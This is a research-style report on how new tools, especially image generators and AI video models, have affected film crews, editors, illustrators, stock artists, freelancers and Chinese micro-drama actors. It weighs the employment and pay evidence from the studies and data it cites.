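Evidence on entry-level work is limited because the employer survey has no separate category for assistant editors. When editors worked on film, assistants labelled, filed and spliced the pieces. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, they now log shots in a database, load video into the editing system and sometimes edit. Camera assistants download files instead of loading film. No official series shows how many assistants each production hired before and after the switch from film.

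Pay data offer weak evidence that one-person crews removed low-paid jobs. The 10th percentile wage for camera operators rose 46% after inflation between 2002 and 2025, much more than the median. Small stations had provided many low-paid first jobs. In 2002, camera operators in Pocatello, Idaho, and Fargo, North Dakota, earned about $8.50 an hour, or roughly $15 in 2025 dollars. Losing jobs like these would raise the 10th percentile, but higher minimum wages could have had the same effect.

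Something similar may have happened to editors between May 2024 and May 2025, when their median pay rose 6.3% before adjusting for inflation while employment fell. Adobe considers this consistent with the loss of lower-paid jobs. Raises for the editors who stayed could also explain it, and one year of data is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Freelancers and the official forecasts

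Counts that include freelancers show much more growth. The bureau's projections office put the total number of editors at 34,200 in 2016 and 43,500 in 2024, an increase of 27%, while the number in the employer survey fell slightly. About 29% of editors, or 12,600 people, were self-employed in 2024. Subtracting the employer survey's count from the projections office's total for 2016 gives only about 4,000 self-employed editors that year, but this estimate is rough because the two counts use different methods.

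A census survey shows an even steeper rise. Data USA's *Television, video, & motion picture camera operators & editors* reports 40,339 people in the two occupations in 2014 and 90,697 in 2024, an increase of 125%. The 2024 margin of error is around 7,000, far too small to account for the difference.

Many of the new freelancers probably work for online creators and small businesses, and many videographers film and edit weddings and corporate events alone. Their incomes are largely unknown. As in stock photography, more sellers may be sharing roughly the same amount of money.

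The Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecasts for these occupations have so far been too low. In 2018 it expected 40,000 editors and 26,900 camera operators by 2026, including the self-employed. By 2024 there were already 43,500 editors and 36,400 camera operators. For 2024 to 2034, the bureau forecast 4% growth for editors, because of demand for content and special effects, and 1% for camera operators, because editors and others are taking over parts of their work. Its projections for 2025 to 2035, published in August 2026, show little or no change in employment across media and communication occupations as a whole.

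## Image generators: stock sites, art platforms and freelance work since 2022

Programs that turn written descriptions into pictures, such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, reached the public in 2022. Artists who worked without them soon sold fewer pictures on a large stock site and posted less on art-sharing sites, and freelance platforms listed fewer image jobs. On a Chinese commissioning platform, however, total spending on one heavily affected kind of drawing rose. National surveys show no general fall in American artists' earnings up to 2024.

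Most of this evidence comes from difference-in-differences studies, which compare the change in a group affected by the new tool with the change in a similar group that it barely affected. The difference between the two changes is the estimated effect, provided both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

### A stock site that admitted AI pictures

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies one of the largest stock image sites, without naming it. In December 2022 the site announced that it would let contributors sell AI images if they labelled them, and the policy took effect about six months later. The site still banned AI from editorial images, which include news pictures and pictures of real brands. Under the new policy, a search for "tennis ball" could return AI images, while a search for "Starbucks" returned mostly images that had to be made without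 AI.

The researchers collected about 3.3 million images using 1,841 search terms, 395 of them linked to brands, and treated each term as a separate market. The table shows how the open markets changed relative to the branded ones from the seventh month after the announcement.

| Monthly outcome | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | −20% |
| Active artists | +89% | −22% |
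| Sales of new images | +48% | −32% |

The paper's introduction says images rose by 78% and sales by 39%, but those are logarithmic changes, which understate large increases. The 119% is also an average across markets in which a term with 20 pictures counts as much as one with 2,000. AI images made up 36% of new images after the announcement, which suggests that total uploads grew by less than 119%.

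Supply grew faster than sales, so each new image was less likely to sell. Before the policy, 24% of new images in the open markets sold. That share then fell by about five percentage points relative to the branded markets.

Some artists withdrew before many AI pictures had arrived. Uploads made without AI fell by 14% in the first six months after the announcement. Those artists may have expected lower sales or objected to the policy, so lost customers may not explain all of the later decline in human work.

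Buyers got a slightly wider choice. Goldberg and Lam used software to describe each image's content as a list of numbers, then measured how much new images in a market differed from earlier ones. On their main measure, variety rose by about 6% overall but fell by about 4% among images made without AI. They estimated quality by using an image's content to predict the chance that it would have sold before the policy. The average chance started at 49.4% and rose by less than half a percentage point, which was statistically significant but tiny. Quality also rose a little among images made without AI, probably because weaker artists were leaving.

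A legal rule gave some protection to artists who photographed or drew people. The site requires a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture, which is hard to supply for an AI-generated face. Uploads of images made without AI fell by 17% in markets that mainly showed people and by 23% in other markets. Sales of these images fell by nearly a third in both, so the rule limited the fall in uploads more than the fall in sales.

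AI images spread fastest in small markets. Total uploads rose by about 163% in markets below the median size and 85% in larger ones. Goldberg and Lam estimate that human uploads fell less in the small markets (13%) than in the larger ones (25%), although they warn that niche subjects are especially at risk.

The study's main weakness is its measure of sales. The researchers could see whether an image had ever sold but not when, so they assumed every sale took place in the month of upload. When they spread sales over later months, the overall gain shrank from 48% to 13%, while the loss for images made without AI was 34%. The loss to human artists is therefore much better established than the growth of the market. The branded markets are also an imperfect comparison, because 82% of their new images sold even before the policy, and artists who left the open markets could have moved into them.

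The site charges the same price for almost all images and sells them by subscription. The study therefore cannot show how far AI would push prices down, and extra downloads do not necessarily mean extra income for contributors.

### Illustrations and comics on Pixiv

Pixiv is a site where artists post pictures in the style of Japanese animation and comics. On 3 October 2022 the American company Anlatan added an image generator for that style to its NovelAI service, at prices from $10 a month. By November, AI images made up about 22% of new illustration posts on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics.

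Given the same instructions twice, the generator would change the buttons on a shirt or the fittings on a guitar. Such changes hardly matter in a single illustration, but they spoil a comic because it shows the same characters in picture after picture.

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) used this difference to estimate the generator's effect. The study followed 674,668 illustrators and 59,887 comic artists who had posted before the launch. Over the next six months, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists.

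The drop was largest, about 15%, among the 1% of illustrators who had posted most often. The less productive half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that beginners may have used AI for sketches or details.

Fewer than 0.5% of established artists switched to posting mainly AI images. Illustrators who joined after the launch made almost 90% of AI posts. Newcomers who relied on AI uploaded about 15 illustrations a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators.

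Human artists also lost attention. Established illustrations received roughly 30% fewer bookmarks than comics after the launch. Bookmarks matter to artists' incomes because many artists use free posts to attract paying subscribers or sell books. Illustrators who drew characters from series that AI users favoured, such as the game *Genshin Impact*, tended to lose more bookmarks. The link between AI competition and fewer uploads was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance. The bookmark estimate is also flawed because illustrations and comics had already diverged in the two months before the launch. Kim and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large comics fair in August.

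Commercial illustrators, meaning those who advertised paid work, did not cut their uploads more than other illustrators did. Their uploads fell 14.3% relative to those of commercial comic artists, but commercial comic artists had increased their uploads by about 12% relative to other comic artists.

The study's most serious limitation is that it measures posts and bookmarks instead of income. An illustrator who stopped posting on Pixiv may have been selling elsewhere, and the researchers could not identify artists who used AI only for sketches. The comparison also covers just six months and an early generator. Comics faced little of the competition because that generator could not keep a character's appearance consistent, so a better one could remove their advantage.

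Artists may also post less to keep their work out of AI training data. In November 2022 the art site DeviantArt introduced its own generator and made members' pictures available for training by default. Lin's *Hiding From Generative AI* found that digital artists who did not use AI then published 21% fewer works there than artists who made physical crafts. Those who also posted on Instagram held work back only from DeviantArt, so the decline looks more like a protest or a precaution than a result of lower demand. Kim and colleagues note that Lin's sample favoured prominent, long-active artists, who may have reacted more strongly than most.

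### A leaked model and Chinese commissions

Three days after NovelAI's image generator launched, hackers stole the model and its code. Copies soon spread on social media in China, where few artists had been able to use foreign generators. Anyone with a suitable computer could now produce anime-style pictures for almost nothing.

In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) studied 197,068 orders placed on Mihuashi from January 2022 to February 2023. Customers on this Chinese platform post a description and a budget, then choose an artist. The researchers compared full-length drawings of anime characters, which the leaked model could make well, with wallpapers, which they judged it could not make well.

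| Change in character drawings relative to wallpapers | Average price | Number of orders | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders posted | −47% | +235% | +76% |
| Completed orders only | −39% | +223% | +97% |

The paper's summary gives the first row as 64%, 121% and 56%, again because it reads logarithmic changes as percentages.

Taken at face value, these results imply a price elasticity of demand of about 1.9 for all orders and 2.4 for completed ones, both well above 1. Most of the growth came from people who wanted drawings for personal use. Their orders rose to about 19 times the earlier level relative to wallpapers, and the average price fell by 63%. Commercial customers, who need the right to publish the picture, paid about 9% less and ordered 48% more.

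After the leak, artists who had registered before it still won 97% of completed orders. Zhang and colleagues think this was because customers often ask for small changes, which the generators of the time could not reliably make without altering the rest of the picture.

This difference may explain why the same model appears to have hurt illustrators on Pixiv and helped them on Mihuashi. Pixiv viewers can move from one picture of a popular character to another, whether a person or a model made it, while Mihuashi customers want a particular character and need someone to take instructions. Newcomers to a commissioning platform also have no track record, and five months gave them little time to build one.

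The estimates are based on only two types of drawing, character drawings and wallpapers, so anything else that affected either type in late 2022 would distort them. The paper's standard errors are nearly zero because there are so few groups, not because the estimates are precise. The prices are the lower ends of customers' posted budgets, not the amounts artists received. A fall in the average budget may also mean that new customers wanted simpler drawings, in which case the true elasticity would differ.

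Zhang and colleagues conclude that everyone on the platform gained, but they do not report earnings per artist. Total spending could have risen while more of the registered artists competed for it. They also did not measure how many artists used the leaked model or how long an order took them. An artist paid half as much per drawing would have had to work twice as fast to earn the same hourly income.

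### Freelance platforms

Freelance work should respond quickly to a new tool because most contracts are short. Hui, Reshef and Zhou used job histories from Upwork, a large online freelance marketplace, to compare people in occupations that new AI tools could affect with people in less exposed ones. After DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared in 2022, freelancers who offered design, image editing and art had 2.1% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than the comparison group.

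The results after ChatGPT's release were almost the same. TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay* reports a 2% drop in jobs and a 5.2% drop in monthly earnings in a sample of 92,547 freelancers. Because the two tools were released at different times, it is less likely that some unrelated event caused both effects.

Top-rated freelancers suffered the steepest declines in jobs and pay, according to INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*. *From Producing to Validating* (2026), a paper on freelancers' skills, describes the evidence more cautiously, as showing that top-rated workers fared no better than others and only suggesting that they fared worse. The evidence comes from writing-related occupations, so it may not apply to illustrators.

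The main weakness of the study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou is that it covers only the first months after each release, when the tools were poor by later standards and many clients had not tried them. It also cannot show whether freelancers replaced lost Upwork jobs with work from elsewhere.

According to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) used 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 to compare work that AI could easily automate with work that relied more on manual effort. Posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT's release. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi freelancers, reports that they also found a 17% fall in posts for image creation after image generators arrived.

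A 17% fall in advertisements is compatible with a 2.1% fall in jobs per freelancer because many posts never lead to a hire and some freelancers get repeat work without a new public post. Clients with small jobs or tight budgets may also have been the most likely to stop advertising. The study's main limitation here is that advertisements measure clients' interest better than freelancers' income.

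In their review of the evidence, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report a loss of routine tasks on freelance platforms, along with signs that employers there are asking for more complex and valuable ones.

Jing Liu and colleagues (2023) also used Upwork data but found no such loss in image-based jobs, according to *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a paper on freelancers in Kenya. Liu's team examined the period around ChatGPT's release, when ChatGPT could produce only text. Hui, Reshef and Zhou measured the change in image work from the release of image generators, so the two studies did not test quite the same thing.

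*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026), a much longer study from the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most exposed category, translation, won about 7% fewer contracts than those in unexposed categories. The gap reached 9.6% in the final year, so the early studies may have covered only the start of the decline.

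Experience and reputation also became less valuable. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with stronger profiles won more contracts. In the final year, that advantage was about 10% smaller in the most exposed work, relative to unexposed work, and demand had moved towards cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang believe clients now see freelancers as more interchangeable because AI makes the quality of their work more similar. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the fall in contracts. When the researchers randomly shuffled exposure scores among job categories, they fairly often found an effect as large as one of these two final-year effects, but rarely found both together.

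The study provides almost no direct evidence about image generators. Its exposure scores, which run from 0 to 1, measure how much a language model could speed up each occupation. Translation scores 0.80, illustration 0.05, photography 0.02 and graphic design zero. Illustrators and designers are therefore in the comparison group. If image generators reduced their work too, the true losses among translators and writers were larger than the estimates. The researchers also started from profiles still visible in March 2026, so they missed anyone who had closed an account by then.

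Competition among freelancers may have increased even where total demand did not fall. A study of 312,143 freelancers, described by Knowledge at Wharton, found that total earnings and contracts on a leading platform held steady after ChatGPT's release while many new freelancers joined. Established workers changed how they competed for jobs. As with stock photographs, the average seller can earn less when more people share the same total.

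### Artists' earnings in national data

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2026) provides the best evidence against a general collapse in artists' pay. It compares artistic occupations with more and less exposure to AI, using national data from 2017 to 2024. Its sources include the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey of employers and the American Community Survey, which also covers the self-employed.

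Earnings in the more exposed occupations did not fall relative to the others. In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis describes most estimates as close to zero and some as slightly positive. The employment results were mixed, and although some pointed to slower growth in exposed occupations, the uncertainty was large. Working hours changed more clearly than earnings, which could mean that artists were spending longer on experiments and revisions without being paid more.

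Makridis also used a Gallup survey of workers, in which artists who used AI said they used it mostly for ideas, drafts, learning and routine tasks rather than finished work. This fits the view that AI helps artists better than the view that it replaces them, but a survey of workers could easily miss people who had already lost their work to AI.

His method is not well suited to detecting harm from image generators. The exposure index measures what language models can do, and it comes from the same research that Siddiq and Zhang used. If his version also ranks designers and illustrators near the bottom, the people most affected by image generators are in his comparison group. A comparison among artists would also miss any loss that affected them all equally.

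Even without those problems, lower freelance income and stable national earnings could both be true. If an illustrator makes 30% of her income on Upwork and that part falls by 5.2%, her total income falls by less than 1.6%, too little to stand out in national data. Staff designers, whose salaries adjust slowly, may have lost nothing in the same period. National averages also leave out people who have left the occupation and those who sell pictures only as a sideline.

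The number of graphic design jobs fell sharply between May 2024 and May 2025, mostly after the period Makridis studied, and nobody has yet shown how much of that drop AI caused. His results are strong evidence against a sudden, widespread fall in artists' earnings by 2024, but not against losses among online freelancers or later job cuts.

### Comparison with microstock

Several findings match what happened when amateurs began selling photographs online. Newcomers provided most of the extra supply, and supply grew faster than sales. Buyers had more choice. Many new customers on Mihuashi could afford a drawing only at a low price, much like the small businesses that bought their first stock pictures from Shutterstock. Sellers who kept their old methods lost business even where total spending did not fall.

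The market has changed faster with image generators than it did with microstock. Shutterstock had been open for about a decade before supply outgrew demand. On the site that Goldberg and Lam studied, sales of new images made without AI fell by about a third within two years of the policy change. Supply now depends less on how many people join, because a person with a generator can make dozens of images in an afternoon, while a microstock contributor had to take or draw each one.

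Generators also threaten commissioned work, which microstock did not replace. Photographers such as Mark Harmel could fall back on commissions because stock libraries only offered existing pictures. A generator makes a new picture to order, and the number of advertisements for freelance image work fell soon after generators appeared. The growth in commissions on Mihuashi shows that demand can still rise when customers want an artist to revise a picture with them, but better editing tools would weaken the artist's advantage.

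Microstock customers still bought their pictures, but a client with an image generator can make one without hiring an artist or visiting a stock site. That picture appears in neither sales nor job data. Platform records therefore show any lost orders but not how many extra pictures people now make for themselves, and those extra pictures create no paid work for illustrators.

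## AI-made micro-dramas in China: the first mass use of generative video

In the first ten months of 2026, Chinese producers released about 550,000 micro-dramas, which are serials made for phones, with episodes usually a minute or two long. That was 17 times the total for 2025, and more than 94% of the titles were AI-made. Cao Shumin, head of the National Radio and Television Administration, China's broadcasting regulator, gave these figures in early November, according to Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026). Many actors and film crews lost most of their work within months, while small teams, some with no film training, began making dramas on computers.

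### The industry before February 2026

Micro-drama revenue grew from less than 1 billion yuan in 2020 to about 100 billion yuan (nearly $15 billion) in 2025, roughly twice China's cinema box office. *2025 Report on China's Micro-Drama Industry and Employment*, a Peking University study by Zhang Dandan, Jiang Shaoxiang and colleagues (2026), is the best description of the industry in that period. A typical crew had 60 to 90 people, compared with more than 200 for a traditional television series, and filmed a whole drama in five to ten days.

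Some productions were smaller. The AI-generated digest published with Caixin's *How AI Took Over China’s Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026) describes a crew of nearly 40, a week of preparation, three to five days of shooting and a budget of 300,000 to 400,000 yuan.

Zhang Dandan and colleagues estimate that the industry directly employed about 690,000 people in 2025: 450,000 production staff (including writers and editors), 32,000 main actors and 207,000 extras. China has no official employment statistics for micro-dramas, so the researchers modelled these numbers from fieldwork, interviews and stated assumptions. They also estimate 36.85 million person-days of direct work, or about 53 days per person, so many of the 690,000 must have worked in micro-dramas occasionally or between other jobs.

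Crews in Zhengzhou, a production centre in central China, routinely worked 14 to 16 hours a day, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Short-Drama Boom Was Built on Speed. Then AI Got Faster*.

Much of the money came from video platforms. Hongguo, a micro-drama app owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, guaranteed many producers 200,000 to 350,000 yuan per title in 2025, which covered their costs. But costs were rising quickly. A Zhengzhou producer interviewed for Xiutai's *Between Zhengzhou and Hengdian* (2026) said a drama that once cost 200,000 yuan now cost 1.2 million to 1.5 million, largely because popular actors kept raising their fees.

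### What Seedance 2.0 changed

In February 2026, ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, a video model that could generate polished, realistic footage for about 1 yuan (15 US cents) per second. The AI dramas of 2025 had mostly looked like animated comics. By the second quarter of 2026, nearly 90% imitated live actors, according to an industry association report described in China News Service's *Micro-Dramas' Second-Quarter Results* (2026).

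Two accounts show how studios work with such models. Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026) describes a company in Wuxi, and McCarthy and Jiang, in *Quiet on set. How AI transformed China’s microdrama scene*, describe a student's start-up in Jinan. Together they give this sequence:

1. **Script.** The team condenses a novel or asks software for an outline based on popular dramas and online trends. A team leader checks it before the software drafts dialogue.
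2. **Design.** Artists generate the characters, costumes, locations and props, and save them for use in later scenes.
3. **Storyboard.** The team divides the story into shots. At the Wuxi studio, staff can place characters and objects in a three-dimensional space to show the model where each one belongs.
4. **Generation.** Staff write instructions for each shot, covering the action, lens, lighting and camera movement. Workers called "card-pullers" run the instructions again and again until they get a usable clip.
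5. **Editing.** An editor joins the clips. The Wuxi studio also has a model that scores the drama on more than ten criteria, such as whether the ending will make viewers want the next episode.

In AI-made micro-dramas, design work replaces casting, costume hire and location scouting, and video generation replaces the film set and its actors, camera operators, lighting technicians and stunt performers. People still do the writing, choosing and editing, but each title takes less of this work.

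A production firm told McCarthy and Jiang that five people could make a 120-minute drama of ordinary quality in about a week for 15,000 yuan. At 1 yuan per second, it costs 7,200 yuan to generate 120 minutes of video once, so the budget covers only about two attempts at each shot, even if no one is paid.

More ambitious productions cost far more. The science-fiction series *Guixu* used about 2,000 yuan of computing power per finished minute. If all of that paid for generating video at 1 yuan per second, its creator generated about 33 seconds for every second he kept.

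These differences help explain why estimates of the saving vary so much. Xinhua reports that premium AI dramas cost about a tenth as much as comparable live-action ones in early 2026. Xiutai puts the cost at less than half, while Huxiu's *The Great Retreat of Short-Drama Actors* (2026) puts it at a fiftieth. China National Radio's *AI Micro-Dramas Reach 95%* (2026) reports that some companies found no real saving because they had to generate shots so many times. These companies kept AI as a supporting tool and filmed about 90% of each new drama with real people.

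### How many dramas, and how many viewers?

The main counts for 2026 come from the regulator and two industry associations.

| Period | Titles released | Share made with AI | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 128,000 | 95% | China Netcasting Services Association |
| April–June | 239,000 | 64% | China Netcasting Services Association |
| January–August | 430,000 | over 90% | Broadcasting regulator |
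| January–September | 490,000 | over 90% | Beijing Netcasting Services Association |
| January–October | 550,000 | over 94% | Broadcasting regulator |

Beijing Review's *The rise of AI-generated micro-dramas* (2026) gives the quarterly figures, Chen Hanyang's *430,000 Micro-Dramas Released in First Eight Months* (2026) gives the eight-month figure, and Xinhua's *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (2026) gives the nine-month figure.

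The second-quarter count is hard to reconcile with the others. It includes 86,000 live-action titles, but fewer than 33,000 titles in the ten-month total can have been live action if AI made more than 94% of them. Live-action crews would also have had to make more than double the industry's entire 2025 output in three months when many of them had no work. The regulator's figure is more plausible, although it allows for about as many live-action releases as in 2025. Title counts therefore do not prove that live-action output fell, and the evidence for a decline comes from shoots instead.

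Title counts also greatly overstate growth in demand. The Beijing association projects national revenue of more than 120 billion yuan in 2026, about 20% more than in 2025. If producers keep up the pace of the first ten months, they will release about 20 times as many titles as in 2025. Average revenue per title would then fall by about 94%, slightly more than the 90% fall in the cost of a premium drama.

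AI titles also account for a much smaller share of revenue than of releases. The analytics firm DataEye forecast that AI dramas would earn 40 billion yuan in 2026, about a third of the projected national total.

Very few titles attract a large audience. Huang Qiang, an executive at the technology company Kunlun Tech, counted about 2,450 hits among the 490,000 titles released by September, or 0.5%. DataEye's figures for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, are similar. Of the 221,900 AI titles released there in the first half of the year, 1,055 passed 100 million plays and 2,886 passed 50 million.

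DataEye treats 50 million plays as the break-even point and concludes that 98.7% of AI dramas lose money. That share is probably too high, because a drama that cost 15,000 yuan should need far fewer plays to break even than one that cost 200,000. Still, producers can release thousands of dramas that hardly anyone watches, and each one counts as much as a hit in the official total.

Some of the growth in viewing is real. Hongguo had 168 million daily users in July 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Those users also watch live-action dramas, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI titles.

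### Could the total amount of work have held up?

AI dramas need far fewer people than live-action ones, but there are many more of them. The table gives a rough idea of the combined effect. It assumes that:

- all 32,000 or so titles in 2025 were live action, with crew sizes and shooting times in the middle of the ranges given by Zhang Dandan and colleagues;
- live-action production halved in 2026;
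- AI releases continue at the pace of the first ten months, and each takes five people a week.

| | Titles a year | People per title | Days per title | Total person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live action, 2025 | 32,000 | 75 | 7.5 | 18.0 million |
| Live action, 2026 | 16,000 | 75 | 7.5 | 9.0 million |
| AI, 2026 | 620,000 | 5 | 7 | 21.7 million |

On these assumptions, total work rises by about 70%, even though actors and film crews lose half of theirs. The total would stay level if the average AI drama took about 15 person-days, for example three people working for five days.

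The live-action rows leave out writing, preparation and editing. The Peking University estimate of 36.85 million person-days includes writing and post-production. If we start from that estimate instead, an AI drama would need to take about 30 person-days to replace the lost work.

Prices suggest that many dramas take less work. By mid-2026 the Jinan start-up was accepting projects for as little as 150 yuan per minute, or 18,000 yuan for a 120-minute drama. Generating every shot twice would cost 14,400 yuan. The remaining 3,600 yuan would cover about 16 working days for a graduate earning 5,000 yuan a month, a salary given in Caixin's digest. More attempts would leave less for wages. Total work may therefore not have fallen in 2026, but a fall is at least as likely.

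### Actors and extras

There is no official count of the actors who lost work, but local records, media reports and interviews consistently point to a steep decline in work after the Spring Festival in mid-February.

Hengdian, a town in eastern China with a vast complex of film sets, hosted 4,016 micro-drama crews in 2025 and 1,499 in the first five months of 2026. *From Hengdian to Hollywood* (Xuri Dongsheng 6831, 2026) reports a drop of at least 50% from a year earlier. But the five-month total is only about 10% below the average pace of 2025, so either January and early February were very busy or the drop was smaller than reported. Huxiu puts the fall in live-action shoots at 75%.

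Pay fell along with the number of jobs. The 2025 rates below come from Zhang Dandan and colleagues, and the later ones from Sixth Tone, China National Radio, Xiutai and Huxiu.

| Role | Usual daily pay in 2025 | Examples from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extras | 80–150 yuan | 110 yuan |
| Featured actors | 200–600 yuan | 300 yuan, down from 600 |
| Supporting actors and second leads | 600–2,500 yuan | 800 yuan, down from 1,500 |
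| Top leads | 20,000–30,000 yuan | about 10,000 yuan |

The state broadcaster CCTV reported larger drops in pay in July, according to Chen Xi (2026), in *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters*. Pay had fallen by more than half for leading actors and by more than 80% on average for mid-tier actors, while extras were earning less than 100 yuan a day.

Daily rates leave out much of the loss because actors also worked fewer days. Luo Haoyu, an actor in Zhengzhou, worked up to 28 days a month during the boom. In the three months after the Spring Festival he worked 20 days in total, and his monthly income fell from about 20,000 yuan to 5,000. In Hengdian, an actor with the stage name Junlin worked seven days in June, down from about 25 a month in the spring. Her busy spring suggests that the decline reached some actors later than others.

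Shorter shoots cut incomes further. Xu Peng, a drama school graduate who had played leading roles, told Dahe Daily (*Hengdian Actor Sells Cold Noodles After AI Takes His Work*, 2026) that shoots had shrunk from seven or eight days to three or four. The day rate was also lower, and he would have had to pay for his own travel. He turned the offers down and sold vegetables in his home town. Other actors went into livestreaming, food delivery or theme park performance.

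A few stars did better. Micro-drama actors had more than 40 brand deals by the end of May, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025, and Huxiu reports that the best-known actors were charging more for them. Meanwhile, one leading production company released more than 100 of the 200-plus actors it had signed the year before.

AI was not the only cause. In late February, the month ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, Hongguo began withdrawing the guaranteed payments that had financed many live-action dramas. Caixin's digest attributes the cuts partly to AI's lower costs and partly to Hongguo's profit targets. Yin Jiaxuan, an actor interviewed in *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions* (Jiang Li, 2026), also blamed lower investment across film and television. But some job losses were a direct result of AI. Xu lost two leading roles when a company cancelled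 the dramas to concentrate on AI production.

### Crews, stunt performers and writers

Two large producers each cut more than half of their staff. Zhoutu, in Zhengzhou, went from making as many as 200 dramas a month to about 30, and from more than 500 employees to about 200. Deyu Film, in Hengdian, made more than 400 live-action dramas in 2025. According to Huanqiu, it had over 200 employees at its peak, including nearly 80 in post-production. By October 2026, about 30 people remained.

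Work also shrank on the dramas that companies still filmed. Li Jun, a director at Zhoutu, was shooting a drama in three days that would have taken seven or eight a year earlier. She kept a core crew of about 30 but cut around 10 stunt and special-effects jobs. Together, these changes reduced the labour by 70%, from roughly 300 person-days to 90. Most of the reduction comes from the shorter schedule, which reflects a smaller budget as well as AI. The number of live-action titles could therefore stay stable even as the work available on them fell sharply.

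Stunt and effects workers lost tasks even when the actors kept their parts. Li would previously have spent at least half a day filming an actor on wires for a scene in which the hero falls from the sky. In 2026 the actor lay on a stone table in front of a small green screen, and AI added the clouds and the fall. The shot took less than 30 minutes and saved about 10,000 yuan.

Editors found it easier to move into AI production than camera and lighting crews did, according to Xiutai. An editor's main skill, choosing and joining shots, is still useful when a model generates the shots. Directors could switch too. Li needed only a day or two to learn the work, but it paid about 30% less. Eight of the roughly ten directors she knew who had the choice accepted, but she refused.

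Writers were in a stronger position at first. The number working with Hongguo grew roughly ninefold in 2025. In March 2026 a manager at China Literature, a large online publisher, called screenwriters the industry's scarcest talent, according to Caixin's *China’s Short-Drama Makers Rush to Ride AI Boom as Production Costs Plunge* (2026). Every AI drama needs a story, so more titles meant more scripts. But the Wuxi studio's software can already draft outlines and dialogue, and there is too little evidence on writers' pay to show whether they gained. Companies that own popular novels clearly gained, with China Literature's revenue from micro-dramas and AI comics more than tripling to over 430 million yuan.

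### New teams and falling prices

Some of the biggest AI hits came from people outside the industry. Six people, including a former ride-hailing driver and a delivery worker, made *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, which has 1,000 episodes and more than 4 billion views. One person with no formal film training made *Guixu* for about 200,000 yuan, and it passed 100 million views. An office worker known as A Yan began making AI videos in April and was soon earning several times his salary.

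These are among the very few successes, so they are a poor guide to what a new team can expect to earn. The team behind another hit, *The Inverse Zone*, was also small, but one of its three members had studied directing. *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China's screen industry* (Li and Li, 2026) reports that the team spent nearly two months preparing the series, and that people still handled the script, characters, cinematography and post-production.

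Prices also collapsed for teams that make AI dramas for clients. The Jinan start-up charged 1,000 yuan per minute at first, but within months it was accepting 150. Its founder, Tan Chen, blamed a rush of new competitors and the middlemen who took a share of each fee. Caixin's digest reports a similar fall, from 800–1,000 yuan to 200, which left little after the cost of computing power. Stock photographers went through the same kind of squeeze, but over several years.

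### Disputes over faces and voices

Some AI studios bought real people's faces cheaply. China National Radio found companies paying 100 to 1,500 yuan for permanent rights to a person's likeness. An extra or supporting actor earned about that much for one day's work in 2025, but the companies can use the likeness in any number of dramas.

Some actors had to provide voice recordings and data on their appearance to keep working, then lost their jobs anyway, according to gen-ai.news' *AI-generated videos are already displacing actors and livestreamers across China's entertainment industry* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report. The article also describes a rise in AI-related labour disputes.

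Well-known actors have a better chance of winning compensation, and at least one has done so in court. Yu Shutian, a less famous actor, believed her face had been blended into an AI character, but she did not sue because she thought she could never prove it. Tan's production company switched to cartoons to avoid accidentally generating a real actor's face.

### Regulation and subsidies

China's regulator wants to limit the damage to live-action production without stopping AI dramas. *Regulator Restates Support for Live-Action Micro-Dramas* (Bai Ying, 2026) reports that on 5 November an official summed up the policy as supporting live action and regulating AI. The policy aims to help live-action dramas through funding, recommendation algorithms and awards, and to stabilise the number of AI dramas and improve their quality.

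Rules that took effect on 1 September require a visible label on every episode made with AI. Producers also need explicit consent to use a person's face or voice, and platforms must have people review every drama before release. By mid-September the regulator had removed 68,000 titles for violations such as vulgarity and piracy. AI dramas made up more than 90% of the offending content, but they also made up more than 90% of all releases, so this does not show that they broke the rules more often.

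The platforms have put money into both live-action and AI dramas. In May ByteDance pledged 1.5 billion yuan for live-action dramas, compared with the 2.5 billion yuan Hongguo invested in 2025, and six large platforms announced plans to invest at least 6 billion yuan. Hongguo also offered 3 million yuan in guaranteed funding for AI projects, and Tencent and Kuaishou ran AI competitions and reward schemes.

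Live-action filming picked up somewhat from May and June, mainly for expensive productions and very cheap ones. Zhoutu's founder, Wang Huan, was reluctant to rely on platform money again after Hongguo's sudden withdrawal. It will be hard to tell whether any recovery comes from platform subsidies or from viewers' preference for real actors.

### Why micro-dramas were easy to automate

Micro-dramas suit current video models unusually well. A model has to keep a face or a room consistent for only a few seconds at a time, and viewers watch on a small screen. The plots are formulaic, and online novels supply plenty of them. Stars also mattered less than in traditional television, according to Zhang Dandan and colleagues, so producers could replace most of the cast without losing a famous name.

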